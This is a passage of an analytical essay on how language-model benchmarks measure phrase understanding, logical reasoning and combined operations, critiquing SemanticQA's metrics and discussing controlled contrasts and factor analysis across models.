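| Kimi K2 | 48.7 | 52.4 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.3 | 56.0 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43.6 | 47.9 | 58.3 |

Claude ranks second when explanations are scored by METEOR, fourth when they are left out, and fifth when they are scored by BERTScore. The last column differs so much from the first because BERTScore hardly separates the models, whose averages for the three explanation tasks all lie between 88.9 and 90.9. On noun compounds, Claude leads o3 by 31.5 points on METEOR but by only 0.6 points on BERTScore (94.4 to 93.8). With BERTScore, explanations have a nominal weight of a quarter but almost no influence, as with the ROUGE-L scores on the leaderboard for long inputs.

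GPT-5 comes first and Gemma last in all three columns, so the choice of metric changes the ranking only in the middle of the table. But GPT-5 is the sole leader on only five of the nine extraction and classification scores, and it ties for first on a sixth. DeepSeek-R1 extracts the most idioms and verb-particle constructions, and Claude extracts the most collocations.

The same results give a rough check on whether ability carries over from one operation to another. When each model's zero-shot scores are averaged by operation, the rank correlation between classification and extraction is 0.71, which fits a shared ability. The correlation between extraction and explanation is close to zero, whether explanations are scored with METEOR or BERTScore. DeepSeek-R1, for example, is third best at extraction and worst at explanation. This lack of correlation is perhaps the best support in the data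 for Liu and colleagues' conclusion, but six models are far too few to establish or rule out a general factor. The correlation could also be near zero because the explanation scores mostly measure something other than understanding.

### What the explanation scores measure

There is good reason to suspect this for noun compounds. The 110 compounds come from Coil and Shwartz (2023), in *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile*, who used them to compare two older models. They had trained T5 on the task, while the much larger GPT-3 saw only ten examples in its prompt. T5 scored much higher on METEOR, 69.8 to 56.3. Coil and Shwartz then asked three people per explanation whether it was acceptable. A majority accepted 96% of GPT-3's explanations but only 65% of T5's.

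The metric went wrong because most reference explanations begin with the second noun and end with the first, like "line drawn with a ruler". T5 learned this pattern from its training examples. For "reflex action" it produced "action performed to perform reflexes", which has the right form but explains nothing. GPT-3 produced "a sudden, involuntary response to a stimulus", which is a good definition but shares few words with such references. BERTScore also rated T5 higher, by 95.3 to 91.9, so switching to that metric would not have corrected the mistake.

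The gap between Claude's 77.2 and o3's 45.7 could therefore reflect a difference in wording more than in understanding. Claude may tend to answer in the same form as the references. We can't tell from Liu and colleagues' scores, because they come from automatic metrics rather than from people who read the explanations.

The effect of worked examples supports the same conclusion. With a few examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's METEOR score for noun compounds rises from 31.4 to 68.3. GPT-5's ROUGE-L score on the same task rises from 56.4 to 77.7 with five examples. A few examples can show a model what an answer should look like, but they can't have taught it what a hundred other noun compounds mean. Liu and colleagues attribute such gains mainly to models imitating the examples, and warn that high explanation scores are not conclusive evidence that a model has the meaning right.

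That warning weakens their own inference. If the explanation scores partly measure imitation, a model that explains well but extracts badly may have one level of competence and a style that raises its explanation scores, rather than two separate levels of competence.

### Finding a phrase and then explaining it

Liu and colleagues also tested sequences of operations, such as extracting an idiom and then explaining it. An explanation of the wrong phrase earns nothing, so the overall score is a product:

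overall score = extraction accuracy × conditional score,

where the conditional score is the average score on the phrases that the model extracted correctly. GPT-5's results are typical:

| Phrase type | Examples in prompt | Extraction accuracy | Conditional METEOR | Overall METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms | 0 | 48.3 | 17.4 | 8.4 |
| Idioms | 5 | 59.3 | 17.1 | 10.1 |
| Collocations | 0 | 26.2 | 37.6 | 9.9 |
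| Collocations | 5 | 41.3 | 41.8 | 17.3 |

Multiplication is the natural way to combine scores for tasks done in series. An average would describe these sequences badly. In the first row, the mean of 48.3 and 17.4 is about 33, four times the overall score.

The overall score is the conditional score multiplied by extraction accuracy, so any positive conditional score is higher than the overall score when accuracy is below 100%. Liu and colleagues take this gap as an indication that extraction is the main bottleneck, but it would exist even if extraction were the easier step. The results with examples in the prompt are better evidence. GPT-5's overall score for idioms rises from 8.4 to 10.1 entirely because extraction improves, and most of the gain for collocations has the same cause. This shows where examples help, though not necessarily which step is harder. A perfectly good explanation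 in unexpected words can get a METEOR score of 17, so that score can't be compared with an extraction accuracy of 48%.

The sequences that end in classification are easier to interpret, because both steps have right and wrong answers. In the zero-shot setting, GPT-5 correctly extracts a collocation and assigns it to one of eight relations 38.8% of the time. On the separate tasks, it scores 36.7% for extracting collocations and 75.4% for classifying them. If successes on the two were independent, it would get both right only 27.7% of the time. Liu and colleagues see such results as a sign that models struggle to combine operations "even when individual operations perform well in isolation", but if combining were a difficulty of its own, GPT-5's score on the sequence should be below 27.7%, not well above it.

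The same calculation is possible for idioms and noun compounds, and for DeepSeek-R1:

| Model and phrase type | Expected from separate tasks | Achieved in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, idioms | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-5, collocations | 27.7 | 38.8 |
| GPT-5, noun compounds | 43.0 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, idioms | 49.3 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, collocations | 21.0 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, noun compounds | 30.9 | 33.2 |

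In four of the six cases, the score on the sequence was higher than expected. The comparison is rough because the separate tasks use different sentences from each other and probably from the sequences too, but it gives no sign of a consistent penalty for combining operations. The low overall scores are mostly what multiplying two imperfect scores would produce.

### More categories, lower scores

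Liu and colleagues also varied the difficulty of one operation while leaving the type of phrase alone. They asked models to classify collocations into 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 relations, using 30 sentences per relation. For 2, 4 and 8 relations they averaged over randomly chosen sets. These are the zero-shot accuracies, along with those of BERT-large, a small older model that Liu and colleagues trained specifically for this task:

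| Model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92.2 | 84.2 | 67.7 | 56.3 |
| o3 | 100 | 93.3 | 82.8 | 65.4 | 53.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 100 | 85.6 | 71.1 | 50.4 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 81.7 | 68.9 | 49.3 | 35.4 |
| BERT-large (trained) | 100 | 98.9 | 95.8 | 83.5 | 71.8 |
| Random guessing | 100 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 6.3 |

With one category, no answer can be wrong, so the first column only confirms that the models follow the instructions. Some of the later decline is inevitable. With two relations, GPT-5 picks the correct one 92.2% of the time. If it had to pass that test separately against each of the 15 wrong relations, it would be right about 30% of the time with 16 relations, because 0.922 to the 15th power is about 0.30. GPT-5 did much better than that, so its fall from 92% to 56% doesn't mean that it understands collocations less well when the list of options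 is longer.

The four general models rank in almost the same order in every column. GPT-5 and o3 swap places once, by 1.1 points, well within the variation between Liu and colleagues' runs. This is close to the imaginary world with a single ability, which is unsurprising for one operation.

The experiment can also show which categories a model confuses. For the version with eight relations, Liu and colleagues publish a breakdown of 305 answers that GPT-5 gave with five examples in the prompt. It classified 257 correctly, or 84.3%. It did worst on "non-genuine" phrases such as "groundless accusation", where it got 25 out of 40 right and chose "negative" for nine of the others. For characteristic sounds, such as an alarm clock ringing, it got 32 out of 33 right. The breakdown is more useful to a developer than the overall score. It also suggests that some errors are debatable, since a groundless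 accusation is clearly negative as well as non-genuine.

### How people did on the same tasks

Three linguistics graduate students worked through 100 random items from each task. They extracted 87% of idioms, 85% of verb-particle constructions and 78% of verbal idioms, in each case more than any of the six models, even when the models had examples in the prompt. But the students classified only 47% of collocations correctly, compared with 75.4% for GPT-5 without examples and 82.6% for BERT-large, a model that doesn't generate text.

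BERT-large probably outscores the linguistics students on collocations because it learned from its training examples how the makers of the dataset applied their eight labels, which is largely what the task tests. It is hard to believe that it understands collocations better than the students do. The scores for explaining noun compounds are even stranger, with the students' BERTScore at 80.3 and the six models' zero-shot scores between 91.3 and 95.6.

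Liu and colleagues say that they use the human scores only to indicate each task's difficulty, and that they avoid strong claims about how models compare with people. They list the metrics, ambiguous tasks and differences in answer format as possible reasons for the gaps. They were less careful in the benchmark's 2024 version, then called LexBench, where they concluded that models had reached parity with people. The human scores in the two versions are identical even though the test sets partly differ, which is another reason not to rely on those scores.

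The same problem affects comparisons between old and new models. In the complete results, GPT-4 extracts 70.1% of collocations zero-shot and GPT-5 only 36.7%. But GPT-4's scores were carried over unchanged from 2024, so the two results may come from different tests, and the gap may not reflect a decline in ability.

The students' scores were uneven too, ranging from 47% to 87% depending on the task. Few people would conclude that the students have no general grasp of phrases, because the tasks differ in obvious ways. Differences between the tasks may also explain the models' uneven scores.

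### What a few examples change

A model may fail at an operation because the prompt didn't make clear what kind of answer was wanted, which researchers call a failure of elicitation. Adding a few examples to the prompt may then help a great deal, but it shouldn't help much if the model lacks the ability. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 on the nine scores that don't depend on METEOR or BERTScore.

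| Task | Claude, no examples | o3, no examples | Claude, five examples | o3, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify idioms | 72.5 | 57.1 | 78.0 | 83.5 |
| Classify collocations | 67.5 | 72.1 | 76.1 | 83.6 |
| Classify noun compounds | 51.0 | 65.2 | 70.1 | 63.5 |
| Extract idioms | 68.5 | 65.1 | 72.0 | 74.7 |
| Extract collocations | 40.1 | 37.7 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Extract noun compounds | 45.1 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
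| Extract verb-particle constructions | 69.8 | 67.9 | 82.0 | 77.3 |
| Extract light-verb constructions | 16.1 | 25.6 | 37.2 | 36.9 |
| Extract verbal idioms | 41.9 | 51.4 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The two models' zero-shot scores differ by more than ten points on three tasks. With five examples, two of these gaps reverse. Claude goes from leading by 15.4 points to trailing by 5.5 on classifying idioms, and o3 goes from leading by 14.2 points to trailing by 6.6 on classifying noun compounds. Anyone who chose a model for either task by its zero-shot score would have picked the lower-scoring one for use with five examples.

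The 57.1 for o3 is suspicious, because three examples raise it to 79.5 and GPT-5 scores 82.8 without any. The form of o3's answers may have lowered its score. Liu and colleagues wrote separate rules for reading each model's output, and an answer that the rules misread counts as wrong. On the project's website, SemanticQA's *Empirical findings* gives o3 a zero-shot score of 81.5 on this task. The website's tables disagree with the paper in other places too, so mixing numbers from the two would be unsafe. If o3 had scored 79.5 without examples, its average over all twelve scores would have been 51.8 instead of 49.9, putting it ahead of Claude.

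Collocation extraction shows even more clearly how much scores can depend on the prompt. Without examples, the six models score between 31.5% and 40.1%, and with five examples between 64.3% and 72.7%. The models probably knew more about collocations than their zero-shot scores reflect, since five examples could hardly teach them enough to gain about 30 points. Liu and colleagues print a sample item that might confuse a model. Its sentence is about someone who gets up when the alarm clock rings, and the correct answer is "alarm clock rings". But the item describes the relation as a strong or intense degree, although the benchmark has a separate relation for characteristic sounds. This may be a mistake only in the illustration, but similar mistakes in the test items would make the zero-shot task partly guesswork.

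Definitions can help, as examples do. When Liu and colleagues added the type of verbal construction and its definition to an extraction prompt without examples, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 51.6% to 64.1% and GPT-5's from 52.0% to 59.6%. When the prompt already had five examples, the definition raised DeepSeek-R1's score by only 1.2 points, presumably because the definition and examples provide much of the same information.

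Examples don't always help. GPT-5's accuracy on verbal idioms fell from 56.2% to 50.5% when the prompt included five examples. Zero-shot results are still useful when examples would improve them, because many users don't put examples in their prompts, and a model that needs none is better for them. But needing no examples reflects how well a model infers what the tester wants, which may have little to do with how well it handles phrases.

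### A weak operation or a weak spot

One large gap remains with five examples in the prompt, where o3 extracts 78.6% of noun compounds and Claude only 62.1%. This 16.5-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points with 720 sentences, making the gap about seven times as large. Small tests are more of a problem for small differences, such as the 2.7 points between the two models on extracting idioms.

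Claude really is worse than o3 at extracting noun compounds, but the weakness is specific to that combination of phrase type and operation, or even to one dataset. On the other five extraction tasks, the two models score within five points of each other when given examples, and Claude is ahead on three. Claude also classifies noun compounds better than o3 does.

The published sample item for this task suggests a possible cause. The correct answer is "Paris fashion", but the sentence also contains another noun compound, "rhombus shape", even though the prompt says there is only one. The dataset was meant to test compounds with proper names, so a model that answers "rhombus shape" has found a noun compound and still gets no credit. It is unclear how many of the 720 sentences have this problem, and finding out whether it explains the gap would require checking Claude's wrong answers. Unlike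 a profile, that check could distinguish a failure to recognize compounds from a different guess about which one to return.

Scores for the same operation can also differ greatly between sets of sentences. In zero-shot tests, GPT-5 extracts 67.6% of idioms when extraction is its only task and 48.3% when it has to explain them afterwards. When it has to classify them afterwards, its extraction accuracy must be about 83%, because it gets both steps right for 65.9% of idioms and correctly classifies 79.3% of those it extracts correctly. Having to explain an idiom later is unlikely to make it so much harder to find, so the sentences are the more likely reason. DeepSeek-R1 scores 69.4%, 51.3% and 73%, slightly ahead of GPT-5 in the first two settings and ten points behind in the third, so which model scores higher can depend on the setting.

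If each operation relies on a separate ability, different tests of the same operation should give similar results. But if two tests of idiom extraction can disagree by 35 points for one model, then a difference of that size between extraction and classification is weak evidence about the operations. GPT-5's zero-shot extraction scores also vary by phrase type, from 28.9% for light-verb constructions to 74.2% for verb-particle constructions. By the same reasoning, one could argue that models have strengths in particular phrase types rather than in particular operations.

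The word "transferable" is also a problem, because Liu and colleagues didn't test transfer. They trained some small models, but they tested each one on the same task they had trained it on.

The small models show that a model can, in principle, do one operation without being able to do another. BERT-large extracts 67.2% of idioms, almost the same share as GPT-5 zero-shot, and beats it on noun compounds and collocations. But BERT-large works by labeling words and can't explain anything. Given five examples, GPT-5 overtakes it on all three phrase types. *Archaeology at WE-2026 PARSEME 2.0 Subtask 1 and 2* (Roscan and Nisioi, 2026) reports a similar result for Romanian, where a specialized model that labels words identified phrases better than general language models with a few examples in the prompt. The paper proposes using the specialized model to identify the phrases and a general one to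 rephrase them. This is a practical reason to score the operations separately, whether or not general models rely on a single competence for all of them.

Roscan and Nisioi's system took part in a competition whose design avoids some of SemanticQA's problems. In *Edition 2.0 of the PARSEME Shared Task on Multilingual Identification and Paraphrasing*, Scholivet, Savary and colleagues (2026) scored systems on identifying phrases in 17 languages and on rewording sentences with idioms in 14. They took the sentences for rewording from the identification test, so the two operations share some content. Many sentences in each language had two reference rewordings, one that changed as little as possible and one that was deliberately creative. People also judged the systems' rewordings separately for the meaning of the idiom, the meaning of the rest of the sentence, and naturalness. BERTScore agreed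 well with these judgments, which suggests that it can be a reasonable metric when the references are more varied than those for noun compounds.

Even in this competition, the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The rewording test uses at most 150 sentences per language, each with exactly one idiom, while the identification test also includes sentences with several phrases or with other types of phrase, such as "by and large". A fair comparison of the two operations would need identification scores for only the sentences that appear in both tests.

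## Controlled contrasts: changing the operation and holding the content fixed

The cleanest way to get a fair comparison is to build it into the test, by giving a model the same content twice and changing only one thing. Nothing that stays the same can explain a difference between the two scores, so the difference must come from what changed. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use matched pairs like this one:

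| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Amy is in front of Bob. Bob is in front of Cal. Cal is in front of Dan. | Bob is behind Amy. Cal is behind Bob. Dan is behind Cal. |
| Question | Is Amy in front of Dan? | Is Amy in front of Dan? |
| Correct answer | Yes | Yes |

The real items have between 4 and 1,024 names, with the facts in random order. In Jiang and Zhai's method, which they call competence-based evaluation, a model counts as competent only if it answers every version correctly at every size.

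For each pair, the model gets both versions right (a share R of the pairs), both wrong (D), or exactly one right (U). Average accuracy is R + U/2, so a consistent model and an inconsistent one can have the same average. GPT-5-mini got 70.0% of the original versions and 72.0% of the reworded ones right, but it got exactly one version right in 32.9% of the pairs. Rewording made 278 right answers wrong and 314 wrong answers right, so the changes nearly canceled out in the average.

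Some of those changes would have happened without any rewording, because models usually choose their words partly at random. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two terms from psychological testing: test-retest reliability, which is agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, and parallel-forms reliability, which is agreement between versions that should be equivalent. Researchers need to measure the first to interpret the second. Randomness can't easily explain a consistent drop, though. When Jiang and Zhai only reshuffled the names and facts, the accuracy of the GPT models changed by at most 1.4 points. Rewording all the facts as well lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's by another 11.2.

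It is harder to build a controlled contrast by changing the operation than by changing the wording. Explaining and classifying need different kinds of answers and different scoring, so a contrast between them is never as controlled as one between "in front of" and "behind".

### Two early tests

The tagged sentence pairs released with GLUE in 2018 were an early diagnostic set of this kind. Each pair contained a sentence and a slightly edited version that introduced a phenomenon such as double negation, and models had to judge whether one implied the other. Because the edits were small, models had few superficial clues to use. On a scale where 0 is chance level, the best of the original systems scored 0.28, so the 0.42 from July 2019 was a clear improvement.

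In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published a more pointed test called HANS in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another had learned a shortcut of answering yes whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first. The shortcut fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", which share nearly all their words although the first doesn't imply the second. BERT, then one of the best models, scored about 84% on the standard test but did far worse than guessing on HANS items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The standard test's average could not reveal this failure because it included few such items.

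McCoy and colleagues largely removed the failure on HANS by adding similar items to the training data, and larger models soon did much better without them. Later models also passed 0.42 on the GLUE set.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, kept the concept the same and changed the operation. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the sunk cost fallacy. For each concept, the models then had to decide whether an example fits it, produce an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it fits or stops fitting.

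The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time both at producing examples and at editing them. They were wrong on about 27.5% of the classification questions, which Mancoridis and colleagues report as a failure rate of 0.55 because they doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't rhyme.

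Mancoridis and colleagues explain why this matters with a formal argument. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every possible example as valid or invalid. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, so a small set of questions, called a keystone, can rule out all the usual misunderstandings. Asking for a definition is one such keystone, which is why an exam can treat a correct definition as evidence that a person understands the concept. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that they understand. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term potemkin understanding, after the fake villages, for cases where a model passes the keystone but misunderstands the concept.

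The argument is sound, but its standard is strict. A single wrongly marked example makes an interpretation incorrect, so the standard doesn't distinguish a misunderstanding from a slip. Someone who knows what a Shakespearean sonnet is may still write a line with an extra syllable. For some of the classification items, experts had labeled posts from a Reddit forum for psychological biases, and a model that disagrees with such a label hasn't necessarily misunderstood the bias.

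The gap could also mean only that using a concept is harder than defining it, as in the imaginary world with a single ability. Differences between models are better evidence. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly equal adjusted failure rates at classification (0.47 and 0.49), but R1 failed at 52% of the edits and Claude at 29%. That difference is about 3.6 times its standard error, but this pair shows the most striking contrast of the 21 possible pairs of models, so the result is a reason to test editing again rather than proof that editing is a separate ability.

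### The same logic in other words

Contrasts in wording avoid the problem of unequal operations, but they can change more than the researcher intended. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on 14,320 prompts about words such as "probably" and "must". A typical prompt states that Savir must be at the party and asks whether it is probable that he will be there. To test negation, they asked the same question in two forms, "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?", and did the same with "invalid" and "not valid". The correct answer to both forms of the Savir question is no.

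With the negative prefix the models were right 52.3% of the time, and with "not" only 33.6% of the time. Some of the best models had the largest gaps:

| Model | Prefix | "Not" | "Not", with the answer key reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |

A model that didn't understand the question would score around 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 can score 17.5% only by giving the opposite of the expected answer quite consistently. It may do so because people who ask "Is it not correct that he'll be there?" in conversation usually expect agreement, so "yes" means that he will. The last column shows the scores under that reading, calculated by subtracting the original scores from 100. Both Claude models then do slightly better with "not" than with the prefix. Gemma does badly under either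 reading, so it seems to have switched between the two.

Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and treat the prefix as the clear version. Accuracy fell from 71.0% on "Is it true that...?" to 58.4% on "Is it false that...?" This drop is better evidence of a problem with negation, because neither question is ambiguous.

Hasan and colleagues also found that many models favor one answer whatever the question, a failure unrelated to negation. Qwen3 0.6B answered yes to almost every question and got 54.8% right overall, slightly better than chance. On questions without negation, it was right 99.7% of the time when the correct answer was yes and 3.0% of the time when it was no. They therefore score each model by its accuracy on yes-questions or no-questions, whichever is lower, which applies the weakest-task rule to a single test. By this measure, only 10 of the 29 models beat chance on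 the questions without negation. They turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results describe models that answer immediately.

Vocabulary can even reorder models that all perform the same operation. Jiang and Zhai used the same hidden orders of names twice, once with "in front of" and "behind" and once with "left" and "right". These are the accuracies on the original versions:

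| Model | Front/behind | Left/right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6% | 64.2% |

GPT-4.1 drops from second place to fourth, and Qwen3.5-27B rises from third to first. On the left/right items, GPT-4.1 answered yes 78% of the time, although yes was correct for only half of them.

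Here a rank reversal appears even though the operation is the same and only two words differ. This weakens one of the better arguments for separate competences, which is that rank reversals between operations are hard to explain with a single ability. If a benchmark tested one operation with the first vocabulary and another with the second, its results would look like evidence that the two operations draw on different abilities.

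Task size also matters. With 1,024 names, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original front/behind versions right, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of the pairs. The errors may come from trouble finding facts in a long text as much as from trouble reasoning about them. Jiang and Zhai always ask about the first and last names in the order, and Amy appears in only one fact, so a model that finds that fact can answer without following the chain.

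### Likely and unlikely sentences

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, kept the grammar fixed and changed how plausible the meaning was. Their benchmark, CenterBench, uses sentences with one clause inside another:

- Plausible: "The cat that the dog chased meowed."
- Implausible: "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail."

A model that works out who did what from the grammar should do equally well on both sentences, while one that relies on what dogs and cats usually do should do worse on the second. CenterBench has 360 such sentences, with one to six inner clauses, and 9,720 questions about them.

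Madhusudan and colleagues report median gaps of 26.8 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14.6 for DeepSeek-V3, all without extended reasoning. These medians give a misleading impression of the overall effect. Averaged over all questions, the gap was only a little over 9 points even for the most complex sentences, because it depends heavily on what the question asks:

| Question | Plausible | Implausible |
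|---|---|---|
| What did X do? | 78.8% | 51.2% |
| Who did this to X? | 74.6% | 59.5% |
| What is the consequence of X's involvement? | 14.8% | 20.4% |

Plausible sentences had the largest advantage on simple questions about who did what, but the advantage reversed on questions about consequences. On questions such as "What did the entity that was chased do?", the gap was only 1.8 points.

The pairs are also less closely matched than the two examples suggest. The implausible sentences use different nouns and verbs, and Madhusudan and colleagues built them by a different method, giving each noun the verbs that belong to the next one. This produced chains such as "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared", which are unusual in more than their meaning. Madhusudan and colleagues reply that familiar word combinations are part of what makes a sentence plausible, so a sentence can't lose them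 and stay plausible. That is a reasonable defense of the benchmark, but it means the gap measures the effect of unfamiliar language in general.

### When several answers must all be right

A researcher can also keep the text the same and ask for several operations at once. Part of *CDR-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can clean and label data, compares single operations with combined ones in four areas: removing personal information, finding and correcting false statements, labeling unsafe conversations, and rating replies on five scales. On average, ten models solved 58.8% of the single operations but only 30.8% of the combined tasks. *CDR-Bench* calls this drop a "composition bottleneck".

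As with SemanticQA's sequences, though, some of this gap is bound to appear because every part has to be right. In the safety task, a model labels the user's message as safe or unsafe, does the same for the reply, and names the categories of risk. GPT-5.5 scored 86.7%, 74.3% and 55.0% on these three operations separately, an average of 72.0%. If the errors were independent, it would get all three right

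0.867 × 0.743 × 0.550 = 35%

of the time. It actually managed 46.0%, so its errors tended to fall on the same conversations. Even if they had overlapped as much as possible, the combined score could not have exceeded 55.0% without the combination making the hardest part easier. At least 17 of the 26 points between 72.0 and 46.0 therefore come from comparing an average with a task that is only as strong as its weakest part.

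The same calculation for all ten models gives these averages:

| | Labeling unsafe conversations | Rating replies on five scales |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 75.6% | 55.2% |
| Expected for the combined task | 40.8% | 5.5% |
| Achieved on the combined task | 47.9% | 4.1% |

All ten models did better than expected on the safety task. Rating on five scales has the largest gap in the benchmark, 51.1 points, and multiplication accounts for nearly all of it.

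The small shortfall that remains for the ratings may come from the scoring rule, which is far more lenient on single operations than on the combined task. A model gets credit if it succeeds with any of three prompts. Suppose it rates each of the five scales correctly 40% of the time, independently. With three tries, it gets credit on a single scale 78% of the time, and the product of five such scores is 30%. The combined task requires all five ratings to be right in the same answer, which happens only 1% of the time with one try and 3% with three.

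For false statements, the models did better on the combined task than on one of its parts. They marked the false passages correctly in 21.8% of the texts when that was their only task, but completed all four steps, including that one, in 28.8%. The longer instructions may have made it clearer what to look for. Whatever the reason, the 28-point overall gap is not evidence that combining operations is difficult in itself.

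Another contrast in *CDR-Bench* changes the order of the operations but keeps their number the same. A recipe contains several edits and one filter that decides whether to keep the text, for example according to its length. GPT-5.4 got the whole result right 62.0% of the time when the filter came first and 15.0% when it came last. Some of this difference may well reflect a real difficulty with judging text the model has just edited. But putting the filter first also reduces the work, because a text that fails it needs no editing.

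*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations better. It tested eight AI systems and three people on 546 single edits and 96 combined tasks in Microsoft Word. All eight systems scored lower on the combined tasks, by between 3.2 and 19.1 points, and the people scored 15.8 points lower. Multiplying the single-edit pass rates would have predicted much larger drops. Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 87.5% of the single edits, and a combined task has 3.3 edits on average, so it would be expected to complete about 64% of the combined tasks. It completed 84.4%. This comparison is rough because the combined tasks may use easier commands.

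Park and colleagues also linked each part of a combined task to the single edits that use the same command, so they could look only at tasks whose parts a system had all passed separately. ZCode with GLM-5.2 completed only two of the eight such tasks in which one edit affects the layout that another depends on, such as rotating a shape and then aligning it. If errors merely multiplied, and an edit the system had passed once would succeed again 90% of the time, a task with three edits would succeed 73% of the time. A result as low as two out of eight would then have a probability below 1%. This outcome is much better evidence of a real difficulty with combining operations, although it concerns one system on eight tasks, and some failures may have been runs that produced no document.

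The arithmetic also applies when the model has to repeat the same operation. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original question and three variations, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes as changes in wording, objects or layout.

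On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and across a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Random errors alone could explain a drop of this size. A model that fails 3% of the time at random would get five answers in a row right about 86% of the time, since 0.97 to the fifth power is 0.86.

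The stricter score is still worth reporting, because a company that runs a model thousands of times a day needs to know that an average of 97% leaves many failures. It also needs to know whether those failures are random. Running the model several times and taking the most common answer will remove most random failures, but it won't help if the model always fails the same questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

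### Newer models and ordinary use

Several of these failures shrink when models can reason before they answer. On CenterBench's easiest questions about its most complex sentences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 80.9% for plausible sentences and 43.0% for implausible ones. With extended thinking, it scored 94.6% and 91.9%. On the medium-difficulty questions, however, the two scores were almost equal without extended thinking, but were 84.1% for plausible sentences and 71.0% for implausible ones with it. In *CDR-Bench*, reasoning raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on recipes with filters by 19.6 points. The benchmark's main results come from models with reasoning turned off, because people who clean large amounts of data usually want fast and cheap answers.

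A fixed test goes out of date once models solve it, as happened with HANS, but a program that generates items can keep making them larger. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort correctly answered more than 99% of Jiang and Zhai's front/behind items with up to 1,024 names. With 2,048 names, it got 94.0% of the original versions right but only 65.0% of the reworded ones. The 2,048-name test also used a different mix of wordings, so the longer list may not be the only cause of the drop.

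How much such a failure matters depends on how often people encounter it. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that deeply nested sentences are rare in real text. If one request in a thousand contained such a sentence, a loss of 38 points on those requests would lower a model's overall accuracy by about 0.04 points. The original questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are also unrepresentative by design, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. A 3% failure rate on those questions is therefore weak evidence about easy questions in general.

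WordEval has the same limitation. Park and colleagues chose commands to cover many of Word's features, whether or not people use them often. On average, the eight systems passed 83.2% of the single edits to tables but only 44.9% of those to pictures, so they would be much more reliable for someone who mainly formats tables than for someone who lays out brochures.

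## Correlations across many models

WordEval's eight systems are too few to show whether skill with tables and skill with pictures are correlated. That requires results for dozens or thousands of models on the same tasks, and a way to find patterns in them. The usual method is factor analysis, which psychologists have used since the early twentieth century to study scores on tests of human ability. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models, treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the test questions.

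The simplest version has a single factor, which stands for general ability, and splits every score into two parts:

score = loading × general ability + task-specific part.

Each task has a single loading that applies to every model, and each model has a single level of general ability that applies to every task. The task-specific part covers everything else that affects one model's score on one task, including particular skill at it, quirks of the scoring and luck. Researchers usually rescale general ability and the scores on each task to have a standard deviation of 1. The square of the loading is then the share of the variance in scores that general ability accounts for. On a task with a loading of 0.8, general ability accounts for 64% of the variance between models and the task-specific part for 36%.

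The one-factor model assumes that the specific parts of different tasks are unrelated, so two tasks can be correlated only through general ability, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. If extracting, classifying and explaining had loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the three correlations between them would be 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Factor analysis reverses this calculation, starting from the correlations and finding the loadings that come closest to reproducing them. Three tasks are a weak test of the model, because an analyst can nearly always find three loadings that match three correlations. With 19 tasks, 19 loadings have to reproduce 171 correlations, and if they can't, the analyst adds a second factor with its own loadings.

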